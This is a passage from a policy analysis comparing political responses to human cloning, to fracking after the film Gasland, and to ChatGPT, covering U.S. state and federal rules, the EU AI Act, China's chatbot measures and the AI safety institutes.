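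Biological obstacles probably did more than ethical ones to stop these people. In the Roslin experiments, 62% of fetuses across all cell types died before birth, compared with about 6% after natural mating. A clinic with similar results would need large numbers of eggs and dozens of women willing to risk miscarriage or the death of a newborn. Primates turned out to be harder to clone than sheep, and scientists in China did not produce healthy monkeys by Dolly's method until 2018, using cells from a fetus.

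Professional norms also helped deter human cloning, because a doctor who tried it risked losing a licence and a career. But Zavos and his former partner, the Italian doctor Severino Antinori, were evidently willing to defy their colleagues. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, despite a broad consensus that it was far too early to do so. By then, gene editing was easy enough for one determined researcher with a small team. If cloning had been as easy in 1998, the lack of a ban could have mattered a great deal.

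The broad ban would have had a larger effect on research. In 2013 a team in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos for the first time, which would have been a federal crime under Weldon's bill. By then research cloning had become less important, because Japanese scientists had found a way to turn adult cells into something very like embryonic stem cells without making an embryo. Supporters of research had less to lose from a compromise than in 1998, but few in Congress still sought one. In the same month as the Oregon result, Representative Andy Harris, a Maryland Republican, introduced another bill to ban both kinds of cloning, but it made no progress.

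## Gasland and the move of the fracking fight to towns and states

Congress did no more about fracking after *Gasland* than it had about human cloning after Dolly. But fracking, unlike human cloning, was already under way, and energy companies were drilling thousands of gas wells, many of them near people's homes. Opponents took their case to town councils and state governments, and by 2015 more than 240 municipalities in Pennsylvania and neighboring states had passed bans.

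Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, releases oil and gas from rock that holds them too tightly to flow. A company drills a well and pumps in water, sand and chemicals with enough pressure to crack the rock, and the sand holds the cracks open. The method dates from the 1940s. In the early 2000s, companies combined it with drilling sideways through thin layers of shale, and this combination takes far more water. The Congressional Research Service's *Hydraulic Fracturing and Safe Drinking Water Act Regulatory Issues* puts the amount for one well at 500,000 to more than 10 million gallons. Much of it comes back up as waste, which companies have usually pumped into deep disposal wells.

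The Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate "underground injection", but the agency did not apply the term to fracking. An environmental group challenged this, and in 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that fracking coal beds for gas was plainly a form of injection. The EPA then studied coal beds and reported in 2004 that the risk to drinking water was small unless companies used diesel fuel. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress exempted all fracking without diesel. Critics call this the "Halliburton loophole", after a leading fracking contractor that Vice President Dick Cheney had run.

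The exemption also covered shale, which the EPA's study had not examined. Shale usually lies thousands of feet below drinking water, so fracking it is probably less dangerous than fracking a coal bed, but the shale industry grew much larger. Few people outside the industry and some environmental groups noticed the exemption until *Gasland* came out five years later.

### The burning tap water

In 2008 a gas company offered to lease land belonging to the family of Josh Fox, a theatre director in Pennsylvania. Fox visited places where companies were already drilling and made *Gasland*. HBO broadcast the film in June 2010, and it received an Oscar nomination the following January. In its best-known scene, Mike Markham of Weld County, Colorado, holds a lighter to his running tap and sets the water alight. Fox attributes this to nearby gas drilling.

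The Colorado Oil and Gas Conservation Commission, the state regulator, had already investigated Markham's complaint, and in October 2010 it published a correction to the film. Methane made by bacteria contains almost no other gas, while methane from the deep rock that companies drill into comes with heavier compounds such as propane and butane. The two kinds also have different isotopes. Both tests indicated that Markham's gas came from bacteria. His water well passed through at least four coal beds, and a state publication had reported "troublesome amounts" of methane in that aquifer in 1976. The commission reached the same conclusion about the gas in the water of Renee McClure, another homeowner in the film.

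The film's website cited Cornell University professor Anthony Ingraffea, who said drilling can cause bacterial methane to move into drinking water. That is fair, because the tests show how a gas formed but not why it moved. But Ingraffea did not say this had happened at Markham's well, and companies had fractured most of the nearby gas wells in 1991, long before Markham complained. The commission's explanation fits this scene better.

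Fox had a stronger case elsewhere in Colorado. The commission found that the methane in a third homeowner's well came partly from oil and gas operations, and a company settled with her. The commission also fined the gas company EnCana after gas leaked from a badly cemented well and surfaced at West Divide Creek. *Gasland* was right that a gas company had polluted the water there, but it wrongly blamed the leak on fracturing.

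The two sides also use the word "fracking" differently. Engineers mean the high-pressure pumping, while many opponents mean the whole business of drilling, trucking and waste disposal. According to the Congressional Research Service, regulators who found contaminated groundwater typically blamed faulty cement, problems in running the well or surface spills, and states had not traced any contamination directly to the fracturing of shale. The distinction matters for policy, even if a family with gas in its water has little reason to care about it. Stricter rules on cement might fix a leaking well but would not satisfy someone who objects to the whole industry.

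### What the film did to attention and local politics

Vasi, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *No Fracking Way!*, looked for the film's effects on national attention and local politics. They tracked national attention through Google and YouTube searches, tweets and newspaper articles from January 2010 to spring 2013. In June and July 2010, Google users searched for "Gasland" more than for "fracking". More than half of the newspaper articles that mentioned fracking that June also mentioned the film. Compared with the month before, tweets about fracking rose by about 6% when HBO broadcast the film and by about 9% in February 2011, the month of the Oscars.

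The film seems to have changed what people discussed on Twitter more than what newspapers printed. In June 2010, "water" rose from 1.2% to 1.6% of the words in tweets about fracking, but fell from 2% to 1.1% in newspaper articles. Mentions of bans and moratoriums doubled on Twitter around the Oscars, from 0.3% to 0.6%, but hardly changed in newspapers.

These figures are better evidence that people noticed *Gasland* than that the film drew their attention to fracking. Drilling was growing very fast in the Marcellus Shale, the gas-bearing rock under much of Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, so attention would probably have risen anyway. The film may also have increased searches for "fracking" by teaching the word to people who already followed the subject under another name. Vasi and colleagues date the Oscar nomination to February 2011, but the Academy announced it on January 25, so their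 baseline month already includes some of its effect.

The local part of the study is stronger. It covers 3,322 municipalities in Pennsylvania, New York, Ohio and West Virginia on each day from July 29, 2010 to May 31, 2013. Fox supplied a list of screenings. The researchers took protests and meetings from the calendar of an activist website, MarcellusProtest.org, and most of the bans from Food & Water Watch, a group that campaigns against fracking. They then estimated how much a screening within five miles changed the rate at which anti-fracking events took place. They controlled for population, income, unemployment, voting, the number of non-profit organisations, and nearby gas wells and contamination. Converted into percentages, their estimates are as follows:

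| Period after a screening | Change in the rate of anti-fracking events |
| --- | --- |
| Same day | About 14 times as high |
| Next two months | About 45% higher |
| Next four months | About 19% higher |

The same-day figure is probably inflated. The researchers counted any gathering to organise opposition, even a library debate, so the activists' calendar may well have listed some of the screenings themselves. The other two estimates exclude the day of the screening, so they are more informative.

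Municipalities with more events also passed bans sooner. Those with twice as many events adopted bans at a rate about 70% higher. Bans spread between neighbouring municipalities and were more common in richer places and less common where unemployment was high.

Vasi and colleagues conclude that screenings led to bans only indirectly, by encouraging protest, but their evidence against a direct effect is thin. When they added protests to the model, the estimated effect of screenings on bans fell by just a fifth, from 0.63 to 0.51, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A direct effect, such as a council member changing sides after watching the film, fits the data almost as well.

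A more serious problem is that activists chose where to show *Gasland*, and they would probably have chosen places where they were about to start a campaign. The researchers tried to correct for this by comparing similar municipalities with and without screenings, and still found more protest in the two months after a screening. But they could match places only on what they could measure, and they had no data on activists' plans. The film probably helped local groups recruit and organise, but nobody knows how many bans would have failed without it. Many of the bans were in New York, where the state was already blocking large-scale fracking.

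### A bill, a study and a rule in Washington

Diana DeGette, a Democratic representative from Colorado, first introduced the FRAC Act in 2009, the year before *Gasland*, according to her office's *DeGette, Huffman, Castor, Schakowsky, Clarke Reintroduce Frack Pack to Protect Communities* (2025). The bill would end the 2005 exemption and make companies disclose the chemicals they use. When HBO broadcast the film, Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress, so the bill's chances were about as good as they would ever be.

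The bill still failed. Cheap gas was lowering energy bills and creating jobs in a weak economy, and many Democrats welcomed it as a replacement for coal. Republicans then won the House in November 2010. DeGette reintroduced the bill in November 2025, and LegiScan's *Fracturing Responsibility and Awareness of Chemicals Act of 2025* (2025) lists 25 sponsors, all Democrats, and no action beyond referral to a committee. Kingdon's theory can explain the bill's failure only through the politics stream, because the proposal, its sponsor and public attention were all in place.

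Congress had also asked the EPA in 2009 to study fracking and drinking water. The EPA released a draft in June 2015 with the main finding that fracking had not "led to widespread, systemic impacts" on drinking water. APM Reports (2016) obtained documents showing that officials had added that phrase to the summary in the last six weeks before publication, and that earlier drafts had put more emphasis on contamination in some places. The EPA's outside scientific advisers also questioned whether the data supported that finding.

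EPA's final report, *Hydraulic Fracturing for Oil and Gas* (December 2016), dropped the phrase and concluded that fracking can affect drinking water "under some circumstances", such as when there are large spills, wells leak or waste is stored in unlined pits. The agency said it could not estimate how often this happened across the country, because in many places nobody had collected the data. The lack of an estimate undermined the 2015 headline that the problem was not widespread, but it did not show that the problem was common either. The report came seven years after Congress had asked for the study and six weeks before Donald Trump, who had promised to support fracking, took office.

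President Obama's administration could do more on federal and tribal land. In March 2015, the Bureau of Land Management issued a rule requiring companies to get approval before fracking there, test their wells, store used fluid in tanks and disclose their chemicals. A federal judge in Wyoming suspended the rule before it took effect and later ruled that the bureau had no authority to make it. An appeals court threw out that ruling without deciding whether the bureau had the authority, and in December 2017 the Trump administration repealed the rule.

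The repeal notice, the Bureau of Land Management's *Oil and Gas; Hydraulic Fracturing on Federal and Indian Lands* (2017), estimated that companies would save up to $9,690 per well, a small sum for a well that can cost millions. Its better argument was that states had regulated fracking themselves. When the bureau issued the rule, 20 of the 32 states with federal oil and gas leases had fracking regulations, and by the end of 2017 all 32 did. That count is a little generous, because it includes Oregon for a rule on injecting water into oil fields. Still, most of these states acted while the federal government was studying the question or arguing over it in court.

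### FracFocus

State officials also took over chemical disclosure. In April 2011, ten months after the HBO broadcast, two associations of state regulators launched FracFocus, a public website where companies list the chemicals they used in each well. The associations, the Ground Water Protection Council and the Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission, paid for it partly with money from the industry's trade groups and the federal Department of Energy.

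Companies used FracFocus voluntarily at first, but two months later Texas passed a law requiring it. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that circulates draft laws among conservative state legislators, turned the Texas law into a model bill, which ExxonMobil sponsored. By 2017, 25 states used FracFocus. The industry had therefore helped pay for the registry and write the rules about what companies could leave off it.

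FracFocus gave people living near wells information that they could not easily have found in 2010. But the laws allowed companies to withhold trade secrets, and in 2015 the EPA found that more than 70% of the disclosures it examined left out at least one chemical for this reason. The registry also made the federal proposals look less necessary. The Bureau of Land Management cited it as a reason to repeal its own disclosure requirement. DeGette's bill would have let the EPA regulate how companies frack as well as what they disclose, while the registry dealt only with disclosure.

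### Denton, Texas, and Pennsylvania's Act 13

Local governments have only the powers their state allows them. *Pre-emption* means a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rules. Opponents of a local ban can use it to move the decision back to a venue where they are stronger.

Denton, a university city north of Dallas, had more than 270 gas wells within its limits. A councilman was planning to show *Gasland* in August 2011, according to a local newspaper's blog that Vasi and colleagues cite. On November 4, 2014, after residents had complained for years about noise and fumes, 59% of voters approved the first fracking ban in Texas. The ban passed even though the industry's side had spent several times as much on the campaign as the ban's supporters. By the next day, Texas's main oil and gas association and the state's General Land Office had sued the city.

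The courts never had to decide the case. In May 2015, Governor Greg Abbott signed House Bill 40, which gave the state exclusive control over oil and gas operations. Cities could still regulate matters above ground, such as traffic, noise and the distance between wells and houses, but only in ways that were "commercially reasonable". Fracking resumed in Denton within weeks, and the council repealed the ban in June. House Bill 40 applied to every city in Texas, so Denton's victory ended up reducing the powers of cities that had never tried to ban anything. (Opponents of state AI laws have asked Congress for the same kind of protection.)

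Pennsylvania's legislature had tried something similar earlier. Act 13, which Governor Tom Corbett signed in February 2012, charged companies a fee for each shale well and gave much of the money to local governments. In return, municipalities had to allow drilling in every zoning district, including residential ones. Several municipalities sued, together with an environmental group and a doctor.

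In December 2013, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down the zoning requirements by four votes to two, but the fee survived. Three of the four judges in the majority relied on a 1971 amendment to the state constitution that gives the people a right to "clean air, pure water" and the preservation of the environment. They reasoned that the legislature could not order towns to ignore that right. The fourth judge found that the law violated due process because it forced towns to break the promises they had made to property owners in their zoning plans.

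Texas cities had no comparable protection. The Texas constitution forbids city ordinances that conflict with state law, so Denton had little legal argument left once the legislature had acted. The Pennsylvania ruling let towns keep wells out of residential areas, but it did not give them a clear right to ban drilling altogether, which Denton's voters had wanted. Pennsylvania remained the country's second-largest gas producer.

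### Bans where drilling had not started

New York stopped high-volume fracking in July 2008, two years before *Gasland* reached HBO. Governor David Paterson wanted regulators to review its environmental effects first, as Transport Topics' *Cuomo to Ban Fracking; Health Officials Call It Unsafe* reported. During the review, which lasted more than six years, well over a hundred towns passed their own bans or moratoriums. Energy companies argued that state law pre-empted these, but in June 2014 the state's highest court ruled that the law governed how companies drilled and left towns free to decide where. New York's legislature could have overridden the court, as the Texas legislature overrode Denton's ban, but it did not.

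On December 17, 2014, New York's acting health commissioner, Howard Zucker, recommended against allowing fracking. He said he had asked himself, "would I let my family live in a community with fracking?" and had answered no. His review found too many unanswered questions to allow fracking, though it did not find that fracking was certainly harmful. The environmental commissioner, Joe Martens, then announced a ban. According to the New York State Department of Environmental Conservation's *New York State Department of Health Completes Review of High-volume Hydraulic Fracturing* (2014), one of his reasons was that the growing number of town bans had reduced fracking's potential economic benefits.

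If *Gasland* helped activists win those town bans, it was also one of several influences on the state ban. Governor Andrew Cuomo had just won re-election. Gas prices had fallen by 62% since the moratorium began, so the state was giving up less money than it would have in 2008. Because the moratorium came so early, few workers or landowners in New York already depended on fracking. Vermont, the only other state with a ban (Fortune, 2014), had no gas industry to lose.

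France acted faster than any American state. In March 2010, its government quietly granted permits to explore for shale gas in the south. Protests spread there the following winter, and campaigners showed *Gasland* at local meetings. Parliament banned fracking nationwide in July 2011, and the constitutional court upheld the law in 2013. The French state owns the gas underground, so landowners could not expect the royalties that made many Americans support drilling. France also got most of its electricity from nuclear power, so it needed gas less. With a presidential election coming, the governing party had more to lose from the protests than from a ban.

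Some of these bans are easier to undo than others. California's regulators banned fracking in 2024, after companies had done it there for decades. The Center for Biological Diversity supports the ban, and its *Tentative Court Decision Invalidates California’s Landmark Fracking Ban* (2026) reported that a judge had tentatively ruled the ban invalid in October. The judge found that the regulators had not shown why the evidence of harm justified a total ban instead of decisions on individual permits.

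New York's ban began as an agency decision too, but the legislature wrote it into law in the 2020–21 budget. In 2024 it extended the ban to fracking with carbon dioxide, which companies might have used in place of water. A father and son who own mineral rights in the state sued in April 2026, arguing that New York has in effect taken their property without compensation (Bloomberg Law's *New York Fracking Ban Amounts to Government Taking, Suit Says* (2026)). The Republican candidate for governor, Bruce Blakeman, promised to lift the ban (Adams's *Blakeman slams Hochul's energy rebates and vows to lift fracking ban* (2026)), but he lost on November 3 to Governor Kathy Hochul, who defends it. Experts told Newsday that he would probably have needed the support of the Democratic-led legislature to lift it.

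## ChatGPT and the AI rules of 2023 to 2025

Anyone with an internet connection could try ChatGPT, whereas opponents of fracking had used a film to show people a technology that most of them would never see up close. Within a year of ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, Italy had blocked it for four weeks, China had issued binding rules for chatbots, and President Biden had signed a long executive order on AI.

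OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by competitors and was surprised by its success, according to a *New York Times* article quoted by Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about AI.

### Why this release moved politics

ChatGPT's chat box let people who could not program use AI directly, as Best, Robles and Mallinson (2024) point out in *The future of AI politics, policy, and business*. Some of these people were legislators. In May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing with a recording of software speaking in a clone of his voice, using words written by ChatGPT.

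Direct use can't be the whole explanation, though. Only 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT in 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The share was 4% among people aged 65 and over, an age group that included about half of the Senate. Most voters, and probably many legislators, knew ChatGPT from the news or from younger colleagues and relatives.

News about ChatGPT was often about how fast it was growing, and nearly every account mentions that it reached 100 million users in two months. OpenAI never published that number. It comes from the investment bank UBS, as Hu reported for Reuters in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly active users in January 2023, up from 57 million in December (ITIF, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok’s or Instagram’s*, 2023). The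 bank relied on data from Similarweb, which estimates website traffic. Similarweb's article on the record, Carr's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*, has a disclaimer that the company's data include "estimations and extrapolations".

The *New York Times* article gave a much lower number, citing two people with knowledge of the figures who said ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day. Similarweb put visits at about 25 million a day that week. Willison trusts the lower number more because Similarweb works partly from browser extensions. Definitions may explain some of the difference, since a person who found the site overloaded and left would count as a visitor but perhaps not as a user. But that can hardly account for a fivefold gap in visits. The insiders probably had access to OpenAI's own records, so 100 million is best treated as a high estimate,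 although they were anonymous and their figures may have been a few weeks old.

The difference between the two figures hardly matters politically, because ChatGPT's growth was extraordinary on either one. Instagram took about a year and a half to reach 30 million users. The higher number also influenced people whether or not it was right. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) call it an estimate in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, but The Option Space, a blog on AI governance, repeats it as fact.

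In two open letters in 2023, researchers presented AI as a problem for governments to solve, which ChatGPT's popularity alone had not done. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week before. *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by March 29, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.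 Officials could not easily dismiss the warning as uninformed because people building the technology had signed it.

No laboratory paused. The best evidence that the letters influenced a government comes from Britain, and it rests only on timing. On March 29, 2023, the British government published a plan for AI that involved no new regulator and no immediate legislation. In late May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and on June 7 he announced an international summit on AI safety. Little else happened in those ten weeks that would explain the change.

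### The main measures and what became of them

| Date | Measure | Legal force | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 30, 2023 | Italy's ban on ChatGPT | Binding order | Lifted after four weeks; a court annulled the later fine |
| July 10, 2023 | China's generative AI measures | Binding regulation | In force |
| July 21, 2023 | Commitments by seven US companies | None | Still only promises |
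| October 30, 2023 | Executive Order 14110 (US) | Bound agencies; some reporting duties for companies | Revoked on January 20, 2025 |
| November 1, 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | None | Later summits moved away from safety |
| November 2023 | British and US AI safety institutes | Can test models but not block them | Both have new names |
| August 1, 2024 | EU AI Act, including rules for general-purpose models | Binding law | Rules for models apply; others postponed |
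| September 29, 2024 | California's SB 1047 | None | Vetoed |
| July 1, 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI laws (US) | None | Removed by the Senate before passage |
| September 29, 2025 | California's SB 53 | Binding state law | In force since January 2026 |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump's order against state AI laws | Binds federal agencies only | Cannot cancel a state law |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Binding state law | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

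### Italy and China used powers they already had

Italy acted first because it could use an existing law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU had adopted in 2016. On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI then blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy.

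*ChatGPT* (2023) set out the Garante's conditions for lifting the ban. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask users their age. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reported that the service was back on April 28.

The Garante's investigation led to a €15 million fine against OpenAI in November 2024, but a Rome court annulled it in March 2026. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the authority in that country, and Ireland had become responsible for OpenAI nine months before the fine. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI’s €15m fine and it wasn’t even close* (2026) explains that the court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. The fine had been the only final GDPR decision on generative AI in Europe, according to Cross-Border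 Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Italy could act within days because it already had a law to apply, but that law's division of authority among countries was poorly suited to a slow investigation.

China already had rules for this kind of technology. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, traces them to 2017, when the Communist Party began to worry that news apps' algorithms were choosing what people read, rather than its own editors. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which controls online content, issued rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021. Face-swapping videos then prompted it to write rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated media, which it completed on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

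The deep synthesis rules already covered generated text, but officials quickly decided they were inadequate. Sheehan (2023) points out in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that the rules had been written with deepfakes in mind. A label is useful on a fake video but does much less about a chatbot's political answers or false claims. The agency published a new draft in April 2023 and the final measures on July 10.

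The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) calls those three months unusually quick. The deep synthesis rules had taken ten months from draft to final text, but the rules on recommendation algorithms had taken only about four. The agency could also reuse the registry created by its 2021 rules, in which companies describe their algorithms and assess their security. The new measures required many chatbot providers to use it.

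The final text was much milder than the draft. The draft required companies to ensure that a chatbot's output was "true and accurate", which no developer could guarantee, and Chinese companies and scholars argued about it in public. According to the Library of Congress's *China* (2023), the final text instead called for "effective measures" to improve training data. It also dropped a fine of up to 100,000 yuan and exempted AI that companies do not offer to the public. China was competing with the United States in AI, and the government did not want regulation to make its own companies fall behind.

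China still applies the measures. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported that 748 services had completed national filing by the end of 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reported another 72 in May 2026. The government has kept adding narrow rules for new products. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes one that requires safety assessments before a company launches a chatbot designed to behave like a person.

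### How ChatGPT changed the EU's bill

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, in a bill that sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, imposed strict duties on high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants, and mostly left the rest alone. A model that can write a poem, a computer program or a job reference has no single use, so it did not fit any of these categories.

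Governments had noticed the problem a year before ChatGPT. In late 2021 Slovenia added an article on "general purpose AI systems" to the draft AI Act while chairing the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws. In May 2022 the Future of Life Institute, which would organise the pause letter ten months later, called for further requirements. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) named GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 as examples and proposed that developers assess foreseeable misuse, register their systems and submit to outside checks. In Kingdon's terms, the institute was a policy entrepreneur with a proposal already in circulation.

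France, which chaired the Council next, wrote requirements for general-purpose AI systems. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*, member states discussed them on May 17, 2022. The Czech presidency went further, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), and proposed that general-purpose AI in high-risk uses meet all the obligations for high-risk systems. The Council adopted its position on December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release and too soon for ChatGPT to have shaped the text.

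Gstrein and colleagues write that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators. This seems a fair description of how suddenly the subject became important, but by December 2022 the bill already included some text on general-purpose AI.

The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, and ChatGPT clearly influenced it. In June 2023 the Parliament added separate duties for "foundation models", the large models behind products like ChatGPT. These duties applied regardless of how a model was eventually used. The Parliament also proposed a new AI Office, as the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* records.

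The Parliament and the Council then had to agree on one text. On October 24 they seemed close to a deal that would place heavier duties on the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy then objected and argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, partly to protect young European companies that were building such models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* calls the question one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied in the negotiations. After a final session of about 36 hours, negotiators reached a deal on the night of December 8, 2023.

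The deal kept binding rules in two tiers. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. Models are presumed to pose such a risk if their training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The Parliament approved the act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

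The attention that made the rules stricter also nearly kept the EU from passing the act at all, because it gave three of the EU's largest governments a reason to fight over a section that had attracted little notice in 2022. A weaker version might have passed with much less trouble.

The rules for general-purpose models, the part of the act that ChatGPT changed most, took effect on schedule in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine the models' developers a year later. The rules for high-risk systems, which dated from the original bill, were due in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late, and European politicians had become more worried about competitiveness. The EU postponed most of these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

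### Why the White House acted and Congress did not

Congress responded to ChatGPT by trying to learn about AI. At the May 2023 hearing that Blumenthal opened with his cloned voice, Altman suggested that a new agency should license the most capable models. Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley published an outline for a licensing system in September. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, had already announced plans for legislation, calling China's rules a "wake up call to the nation". From September to December he hosted nine closed forums where senators heard from executives, researchers, unions and civil rights groups.

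These meetings did not produce a bill that could pass. In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues published a "roadmap" that called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence and left regulation to the Senate's committees. By then ChatGPT had been out for 18 months, and a presidential election was six months away.

Members of Congress already had some drafts on AI, including the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Democrats had been proposing since 2019. It would have made companies assess the software they used for decisions about jobs or loans. The bill dealt with discrimination and errors, but speakers at the hearings also raised bioweapons, election fraud, copyright and extinction. There was no widely discussed federal bill on frontier models when the window opened, so senators would have had to agree on the problem and the remedy at the same time.

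Even a ready draft might not have been enough. In July 2022, a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a national privacy bill that would have required assessments of algorithms. The bill never reached a vote of the full House, partly because of disputes over whether it should override California's privacy law. Congress has had trouble passing rules for technology companies for many years, so the lack of a ready draft explains only part of the contrast with Europe.

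The White House was better prepared. In October 2022 it had published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which Best and colleagues call an executive order, although it was a set of nonbinding principles. A federal standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had spent about 18 months writing voluntary guidance on managing AI risks and published it in January 2023. Biden's staff could build on both without waiting for Congress.

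The AI rules of this period began with promises that companies made to the White House. On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to test models before release, let outsiders look for flaws, protect their models from theft and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September. Several of the first seven were already doing some of these things, which helps explain how the White House got an agreement so quickly.

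Executive Order 14110 followed on October 30. It gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks, most of which concerned their own use of AI or called for reports and guidance. Its strictest provision for companies relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president intervene in industry for national defence. Anyone training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations had to tell the government and share the results of safety tests. This threshold was ten times the EU's, and probably more than any developer had used by then.

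A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order without Congress. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, a few hours after taking office. By then agencies had finished many of the tasks it assigned them, and Trump's budget office kept the requirement, introduced under Biden, that each agency have a chief AI officer. But the duty to report on large training runs ended with the order because Congress had not written it into law.

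Congress did pass one notable law in this area, the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The law owed more to cases of this abuse than to ChatGPT. Its supporters could point to identifiable victims, some of them schoolgirls, and no large company openly defended the practice.

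### Bletchley and the safety institutes

Sunak's summit was held at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration did not require them to do anything. Later summits focused less on these dangers. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, and Vice President J. D. Vance warned against too much regulation.

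Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes during the Bletchley summit. The British one grew out of a £100 million taskforce that the government had created that spring. The American one was part of NIST and had far less money. Both employ specialists to test advanced models, sometimes before release, but companies give them access voluntarily and neither can stop a release. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) criticises much of the campaigning of these years but counts the institutes as the campaigners' main success.

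The British and American AI safety institutes both survived a change of government by changing their emphasis. In February 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to crime and national security. In June, the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both new names dropped the word "safety", but officials in both countries still wanted to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

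### The fight over state AI laws

With Congress inactive, state legislatures became the main American venue for rules on frontier AI. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe. The legislature passed the bill in August over the objections of most large AI companies and several of California's own Democrats in Congress.

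Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He argued that a law based on a model's size could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended that California focus on transparency.

Wiener rewrote his proposal along those lines, and Newsom signed it as SB 53 exactly a year after his veto. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require a shutdown mechanism or annual audits, and its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for these companies.

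New York followed a similar course. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to agree to changes that brought it close to California's law and cut the highest fine to $3 million. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days.

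AI companies and their allies in Washington wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without creating federal rules to replace them. Republican governors and state attorneys general objected alongside Democrats, and some senators worried that it would block state laws protecting children and musicians. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision.

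Supporters of pre-emption tried to add it to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. On December 11, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome. Texas had overridden Denton's fracking ban with a statute, but a president acting alone cannot override California's laws that way. Congress had still not passed a pre-emption statute by early December 2026, when it was considering new bills on frontier AI.

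### What the release caused

The Option Space lists the amendments to the EU's act and the safety institutes among the results of what it calls the "ChatGPT moment". It is right about the institutes. Before 2023, Britain had no plans for a summit or a testing body, and Washington had nothing like the companies' commitments or the reporting rule for large training runs. Officials might have come up with these ideas eventually, but probably not in 2023 without ChatGPT.

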